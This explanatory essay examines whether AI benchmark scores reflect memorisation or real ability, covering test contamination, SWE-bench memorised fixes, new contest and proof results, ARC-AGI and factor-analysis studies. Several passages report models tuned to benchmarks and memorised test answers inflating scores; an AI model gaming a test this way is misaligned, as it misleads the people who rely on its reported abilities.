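Developers rarely publish the training data of language models either, but outsiders can still test a model on questions whose answers it cannot have memorized. They usually know roughly when the model's training ended, so they can use questions people wrote after that. They can also use questions nobody has answered yet.

### How test questions get into training data

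Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the public web, which includes many benchmarks and the forum posts and code that quote them.

A developer can search the training data for copies of test questions. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random 50-character stretches, and looked for exact matches. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called this method brittle because it would miss a copy with different names and numbers.

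Outsiders can't run such a search, but with some models they can measure how well the model predicts the wording of the test. A language model gives a probability, p, to each piece of text based on what came before it. For a question with c characters, the measure is:

(1/c) × (sum of log p over all the pieces)

If one model's log probabilities for a 100-character question add up to −20 and another's add up to −60, their scores per character are −0.2 and −0.6. The first model is more likely to have been trained on the question, although it may just be better at predicting text. Researchers can also prompt a model to recite a question or its answer.

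These methods can show that a model has probably seen a question, but not how much seeing it helped. Comparing the model's scores on old and new questions is a more direct test, as long as the new ones are equally hard. The dispute over the new ImageNet photographs shows how difficult it is to match the difficulty of old and new tests.

### GPT-4 before and after its cutoff

GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He, a programmer, noticed that the model solved all ten easy problems he pulled from before 2021 on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and none of ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard, all ten successes would fall among the older problems by chance about once in 185,000 times.

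Narayanan and Kapoor then tried Codeforces problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before September 5 but none from after September 12. When they gave it a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, despite having no internet access. The problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week, so GPT-4 had probably memorized at least parts of the solutions. This did not inflate the Codeforces score OpenAI published, because OpenAI had used recent problems, and GPT-4 did very badly on them.

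Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to OpenAI's announcement that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass. They thought this exam was probably new, so contamination wasn't the issue. They argued that answering exam questions differs from a lawyer's work, and that the exam tests knowledge of the subject, which language models are good at, more than the practical skills lawyers need.

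Some skeptics questioned the bar exam's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A later review of GPT-4's exam answers gives this doubt some support. In NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, a researcher named Martinez said that GPT-4 had particular trouble with the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work. Testing models on new questions can't resolve this objection, because a model could pass an entirely new bar exam and still be a poor lawyer.

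### New arithmetic problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote a new version of GSM8K, the set of math problems that GSM-Symbolic altered. People wrote all 1,205 problems in the new version, GSM1k, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps to solve, then wrote new ones that took the same number. Other people solved the new problems without seeing the writers' answers, and the team discarded any problem where the solver and writer disagreed. The team also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, since models do worse with large numbers.

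The new problems seem to have been well matched to the old ones. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse at almost every size. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse, which suggests that their makers had tuned them to the old test. But the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

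One explanation is that the leading developers were more careful about contamination. However, Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose accuracy didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspected that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if its training data included the test. Weaker models had learned some arithmetic too. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

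Contamination explains only part of the drops. Models that were better at predicting the wording of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest (0.36). One model with a large drop didn't predict the wording especially well. Its training method may have leaked the right kind of reasoning to it without including the questions themselves. Developers can also raise a score by collecting training data that resembles the test, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

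### Bug fixes that models had memorized

The leading models did less well on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023. Each task gives a model the code of an open-source project and a description of a bug to fix. Hidden tests then check the fix, though passing them doesn't guarantee that the code is usable. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which developers then widely used to advertise new models.

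OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. Engineers had examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for features that the task description didn't mention. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the description never gave that name, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

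The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved from the description, a perfect programmer who had never seen the fixes would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

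OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Claude reproduced the exact four lines that one fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini output another task's description and its fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, but OpenAI had another model check for this and reviewed the clearest cases by hand.

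This is good evidence of contamination, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination added to scores. The benchmark's bad tests also lower a model's score, while memorized fixes raise it. The best score had risen six points in six months, and nobody can say how much of that came from better programming. OpenAI now recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

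### Contests and forecasts

A contest held after a model's training provides both new questions and a human comparison. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, sets six new problems each year and requires full written proofs. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. That September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the finals of a world programming contest for university students, and Google's solved 10. Two and a half years earlier, GPT-4 had failed ten out of ten new problems from an easy category.

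Memorized answers can't explain these results. Many past contest problems and their solutions are online, so familiarity with the style of the problems may have helped, but human contestants practice on past problems too.

Forecasting tests models on questions whose answers cannot be in their training data, because the events have not happened yet. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus that was open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A separate comparison, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), found that ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots were statistically tied. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025, so the bots' forecasts had improved a great deal.

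### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid with a carefully chosen scale gives more, about n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts believed him.

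OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had proved him wrong. For some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements of arbitrarily large numbers of points, n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor, n^0.014, is only about 1.2 when n is a million, but its exponent doesn't shrink as n grows.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Larger number systems can also be placed on a flat surface. Erdős kept this one number system and used more and more prime numbers to find his distances, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. Known theorems guarantee that suitable systems exist.

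*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains why people had missed the disproof. Sawin points out that replacing Erdős's number system with any other single system gives the same result, so there was no sign that larger systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems, but avoided making them ever larger because that approach is hard to control and often fails.

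People chose the problem and checked the answer, but did not guide the proof. OpenAI ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model produced this proof in one go. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), one OpenAI researcher ran the model and two others verified its proof. People then used another OpenAI system to improve the writing. Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument and simplified it considerably. According to *Beyond the Library* (2026), another team had a computer check a version of it, assuming only two older theorems without checking them.

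The model could not have copied this proof from its training data, because no proof existed, and what the data did include about the problem mostly suggested the opposite result. But many of the ideas it used had already been published. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

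Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, suggests judging a proof by how many hints an expert would need to find it. He thinks this one would need fairly few. The first might be "look for a counterexample", which had never occurred to him. He was relieved that the model had not proved the conjecture true, because he thought that would have taken a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to a top mathematics journal without hesitation.

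Another of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes that the right experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they did studying the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. She also warns that one success doesn't show how often models present incorrect proofs as correct. Daniel Litt notes that the best results of this kind came from giving models lists of problems, of which they solved some. A famous problem on such a list may be one of the easier ones.

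### The Riemann hypothesis

It is harder to argue that the Riemann hypothesis was just an easy problem that AI happened to pick. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people had named it in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, as *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains. This limits how far the number of primes below any given size can stray from its expected value.

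Anthropic's Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in August 2026. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that didn't work, while its supervisors did little more than encourage it. It did find a new partial result, but the mathematician James Maynard said there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to the hypothesis itself. The eventual proof seems to have started from different ideas in October, so he may have been right about the earlier ones.

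Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released that proof on November 20. Alpöge contributed much more to it than anyone had to the unit distance proof. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in part, Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guiding Claude to the right place to apply them. Alpöge writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" and made astonishing suggestions. This is one participant's account, and it doesn't show whether Alpöge or Claude could have found the proof alone.

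The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. People only need to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, because programs can check the rest.

The volunteers who maintain Lean's library of mathematics certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the next day. They used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, confirmed with two tools that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Rubinstein ran separate checks and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,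 2026). Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035.

### Were the scores mostly memory?

The proofs show that language models can do more than repeat stored answers. They provide less evidence about how broad the models' abilities are, because a computer can check a proof but not most other work. They also don't show how reliable the models are, since nobody has published a full count of the failed attempts.

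Solving an unsolved problem also doesn't show that these models learn efficiently, which was Chollet's question. Such problems come close to the unfamiliar tasks he called for, but the models had trained on far more mathematics than any person could read.

The claim that contamination inflated scores was right about some models and tests, including the Phi and Mistral models on GSM8K and leading models on SWE-bench Verified, but wrong about the leading models of 2024 on GSM8K. The question remains open for most of the exams in GPT-4's announcement, because nobody could separate the exam questions by date.

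The claim that benchmark scores mostly reflected memorization fairly described GPT-4's success on old Codeforces problems, but it does not hold for language models in general. Later models have solved new contest problems, and even in 2024, the models with the most inflated arithmetic scores could solve many problems that were not in their training data.

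## ARC-AGI, a test built to resist memorisation

In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles he later renamed ARC-AGI, along with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. He wanted puzzles that nobody could prepare for, so that solving them would mean working out something new. Because Chollet was a leading skeptic, success on his test is harder for skeptics to dismiss than success on a test like SQuAD.

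### Colored grids and games without instructions

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, typically three. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid in every pair might contain several blue shapes, and the second might be the same except that the largest shape is red. The answer would then be a copy of the new grid with its largest blue shape in red. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and the solver gets two attempts to produce an answer with every cell right.

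Each puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or facts about the world. The puzzles assume only basic ideas about objects, numbers and space, which children usually have by the age of four. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version but harder rules, often with several steps. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, up from 30 on the first version.

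ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers avoided numbers, letters, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected any level, except the easy first ones, that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

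The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean a typical person would. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished it.

### Hidden questions and spending limits

ARC Prize, the nonprofit Chollet started with Mike Knoop, runs yearly contests and tests frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading developers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize tests contest entries on the fully private set. It tests frontier models on the other set, which it calls semi-private because those models usually run on their developers' servers, which could record the questions.

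Contest entries are also limited to $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. This rules out trying billions of possible answers on a large cluster of computers.

The table separates the two kinds of system. For ARC-AGI-3, it gives results with two harnesses. The standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes between moves, while the provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning.

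| Date | Test | Best contest entry | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | – |
| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | 30% | – |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | o3: 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | Gemini 3 Pro: 31%, or 54% with added software |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | – | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | – | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% |
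| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | – | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% standard, 99.9% with adapter |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | – |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.6% | Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2% standard; GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% with adapter |

The best contest score rose by only ten points between 2020 and 2023, while language models advanced from GPT-3 to GPT-4. According to ARC Prize, Chollet had expected in 2019 that existing methods could not easily beat the test, and these results bore that out. On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

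By March 2026, The Decoder considered the first two versions effectively saturated, but contest entries, which had much smaller budgets, were still far from saturating ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest results came on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The winning systems are open source and run offline.

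### How systems solved the puzzles

The winning entry in the 2020 contest tried combinations of simple grid operations, which might include rotating, cropping or recoloring, until it found a program that turned every example input into the right output. This search is difficult because the number of combinations grows very fast as programs get longer. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step ones.

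Search can still be useful, especially when it is better guided. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that evolves programs and favors short ones. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 contest winner, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

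The jump in contest scores in 2024 came from test-time training. After a model's ordinary training is finished, the system adjusts the model's internal numbers again for each puzzle, using that puzzle's examples as training data, before answering. The 2025 winner, a team from Nvidia, used this method with a fairly small model trained on many computer-generated puzzles. It scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle.

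Some very small networks also did surprisingly well. For each puzzle, CompressARC starts from random numbers and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It has 76,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 4 billion in the Nvidia team's model, and it solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 set. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, improves a draft answer up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

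ARC Prize (2025) called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In a refinement loop, a system proposes a rule, checks it against the example pairs, and uses the errors to improve the rule. This works well for ARC puzzles because the examples come with their answers. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro and raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

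Reasoning models do something similar in their written working, often noticing that a rule doesn't fit and trying another. More working isn't always necessary, though. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

GPT-6 Astra's success on the games seems to owe a lot to its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a shorthand for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for moving two colored mechanisms in order. Other notes recorded which cell to click to rotate an object, or where the player was on a given turn. When researchers let Astra run code in a separate experiment, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols.

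### New methods or more scale?

Chollet and Knoop launched ARC Prize in June 2024, arguing that progress toward general intelligence had stalled and that bigger language models would not restart it. They offered more than $1 million in prizes, in part to test whether new ideas were needed, according to a December post (ARC Prize, 2024). Within two weeks of that post, o3 had beaten the best contest score by more than 20 points.

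The claim of a stall was therefore out of date within six months, but the claim about bigger models has held up better. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that base language models, which answer without first reasoning or adapting to the puzzle, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. In 2024, entries on a public leaderboard could use the largest models and about 1,000 times the contest's computing budget, but they improved at about the same pace as contest entries.

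Chollet changed his view of the systems, accepting o3's result as a real advance in adapting to new tasks. He still held that beating the test took new methods, as he had predicted, and said that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced the result. By January 2026, he and his colleagues were comparing the invention of long written reasoning to that of the transformer network.

That seems mostly right, and the tiny networks are good evidence for it. But it depends on what "scale" means. Long reasoning uses more computing for each answer, and o3's higher score took 172 times as much as its lower one. Chollet and colleagues also say that reasoning models work well only in areas that their pretraining covered, so a large pretrained model was still part of the method. Someone who predicted in 2024 that more scale plus some changes in training would be enough could also claim to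 have been right.

Chollet made a more specific forecast in December 2024, writing that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30% even with a lot of computing power. This was borne out when the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored about 3%, although OpenAI's most expensive setup may have done better.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching the grand prize score on the first two tests now mainly required engineering, but that doing so efficiently still required new ideas. Events that December bore out the first claim, but it is less clear whether the second held. Chen's system met the contest's efficiency requirements, and Faisal credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and adapting at test time. Researchers had used both before, though a new way of combining them might count as a new idea.

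### Fewer moves than people

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions. If people typically finish a level in 10 actions and a system takes 20, its score for the level is (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 50, the score is 4%, and ARC Prize stops the system after that many actions. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

The 0.5% score at launch was very low even under these strict rules. A system that finished only the first of five levels in every game, but did so as efficiently as people, would have scored 6.7%. These first levels were meant to be easy for machines too.

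ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI. It thought that even a system that finished a game might need far more exploration than a person. That forecast has failed. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reports that its expectation still holds for systems that try actions more or less blindly, but that a frontier model that has worked out the rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

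The human baseline is the median among people who finished the level. It leaves out those who got stuck, which makes the result more impressive. However, participants earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so people who tried to save moves might do better.

Astra also cost much more than a person. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. With the standard harness, Astra's highest reasoning setting scored higher and cost less than its medium setting, at 62.7% for about $26,000 compared with 38.6% for $48,000.

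Astra needs little experience of a new game, but counting actions leaves out its earlier training, which Chollet's definition would count against it.

### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize first wanted to test models with almost no software around them, because people can build much of a solution into such software, known as a harness. It told a model that it was playing a game and should try to win, and carried only the text of the model's replies from one move to the next. In one early test, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had developed the harness on three public games, and its benefits did not reliably carry over to other games.

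Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a higher score in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. The method is elegant, but the 99% is weak evidence of performance on new games, because the public games are easier than the hidden ones, and the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with another model and kept the better result.

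OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official setup made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was by discarding its reasoning after each move. OpenAI turned on two general features, one that kept the reasoning and one that condensed long conversations to fit the model's context window. The model then finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

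OpenAI had a good point. A person playing one of these games still remembers the reasons for a move after making it, and neither feature contains any advice about the games. ARC Prize now reports scores with both harnesses. It keeps the standard one because it gives every model the same conditions, and because the organisation thinks a truly general system should be able to manage with its own notes.

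Astra's best score rose by 37 points with the provider adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5%, according to Faisal. Skeptics are right that a score describes a model together with its harness. But the harness can't explain most of the progress in 2026, because standard scores also rose, from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 81.2% by December.

### Practicing for a secret test

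Hidden puzzles prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it on similar puzzles. A model can write new puzzles in the style of the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, there would be few kinds of rule the model hadn't seen. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says its authors believe this happened with the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it.

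Their main example is from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave it puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colors. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC puzzles use for those numbers, so it had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training. This doesn't show that it had seen any of the hidden puzzles, or how much the exposure raised its score.

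So the skeptics' claim that preparation can inflate scores held up even for a test designed to prevent it, though nobody knows how large the effect is. It is less clear whether the claim applies to ARC-AGI-3. The foundation deliberately made its 110 hidden games different from the 25 public ones, and tried to avoid similarities to existing video games. Training on many invented games could still help, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI trained Astra this way.

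### Using a rule in more than one way

A person who has understood a puzzle can do more than solve it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models can too, using the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. A model had to do five things with each rule:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new example
- repair a pair that breaks it
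- work backward from an output to a possible input

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way. Gemini passed all five of the other tasks on only 58% of the puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles, on which no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

Much of the first drop comes from requiring all five tasks to be right. A model that gets each task right 85% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). But the models also struggled with the new puzzles one task at a time, writing a correct program for only 6% to 25% of them.

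Beger and colleagues also found that models contradicted themselves. When a model had written a correct program for an ARC-AGI-1 rule but got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected, because a wrong answer should normally conflict with a correct program. The models also did each task in a separate conversation, so they couldn't see the program. Still, the result shows that a model can state a rule correctly in one conversation and misapply it in another.

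These results support the view that solving a puzzle is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, but they don't settle it. Nobody gave all five tasks to a proper sample of people, who would surely fail some of them. The models also mostly ran on low reasoning settings, and they date from early 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was still below 1%. It is not yet known whether newer models can make more flexible use of the rules they find.

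The claim that AI systems can't work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples is no longer true, at least for puzzles and games of this kind. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but doesn't consider the model generally intelligent, because the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can come up with new ideas rather than discover existing rules. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines capable of adapting efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction". The mathematical proofs that followed make this look less secure, but people can still disagree about how efficient a machine must be and what counts as a new paradigm.

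## Statistics across many benchmarks

Chollet tried to build a better test of general ability. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can be such a test. Their title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the world. He walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

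Raji and colleagues think that researchers treat ImageNet and GLUE as if they covered all of vision and language. Any dataset is finite, and its contents depend on who chose them, when and where. A high score therefore shows that a system did well on that dataset, not that it has general visual or language understanding.

ImageNet's creators wanted to "map the entire world of objects", but they took its categories almost unchanged from WordNet, an English word database built for another purpose. The categories range from single dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In 2011, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Searching for "wedding" or "spice" in Hindi would have produced very different pictures.

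GLUE and SuperGLUE use tasks chosen partly for practical reasons, not from a theory of the skills that language requires. The tasks don't properly test negation, or how people use context to work out what a speaker means. They also mix knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which is open-ended. GLUE then averages scores across tasks, even though the same score can be good enough for one task and too low for another. Raji and colleagues quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but not for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

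Raji and colleagues still want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions they recommend other methods, such as analyzing a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what changes. They don't think more datasets would help, because no collection of datasets, however large, can cover everything.

The skeptics' premise that a benchmark covers only a narrow set of tasks is hard to dispute, but it isn't enough to show that benchmark gains overstated AI intelligence. A driving test covers only a few streets, yet it provides some evidence of how a person will drive on others. Whether a benchmark provides similar evidence depends on how well its scores predict performance on other tasks, which researchers can measure.

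### A bias test that measures reasoning

A test's name is a poor guide to what it measures. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must then answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just be bad at reasoning.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. This is a failure of construct validity, and it matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

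Few benchmark makers check for such problems thoroughly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The review found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

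Some of these judgments are debatable, since pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately about the same papers. A benchmark can also be valid even if its makers never demonstrated that. But the review supports the complaint that researchers often named a test after a broad ability without showing that the test measured it.

### Scores that rise together

The best evidence against the skeptics comes from comparing many models on many tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He suggested that one common factor, which he called general intelligence, explained this.

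In the simplest version, each test-taker has one number for the common factor, and:

score on a test = (the test's loading × the common factor) + whatever is specific to that test

The loading measures how closely the test follows the factor. If all scores have the same spread and only the factor connects two tests, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for, here 81% and 64%.

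Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a common factor behind the test scores of 591 models. All pairs of the 12 tests correlated positively, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. But nine of the tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, so some of the agreement is unsurprising. Ilić and Gignac also noted that their tests covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human intelligence test. They declined to call the factor general intelligence, and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only learned expertise.

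Other papers that found the same pattern with different models and tests include *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation the main factor accounts for |
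|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods. The main component also tends to account for a higher percentage of the variance when there are fewer tests. With five tests, it accounts for at least 20% even if the tests have nothing in common.

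Ruan and colleagues used the pattern to predict how well models would do as agents, after summarizing each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks in a few numbers. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's agent scores. This is the kind of evidence the driving test requires, because ordinary benchmark scores predicted results on a different kind of task.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a capabilities index, which lets it compare models that took different tests. The index gives each model a single capability number, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which reflects how quickly scores on it rise toward the maximum. In a separate analysis of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 between tests in different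 categories.

### One ability or many?

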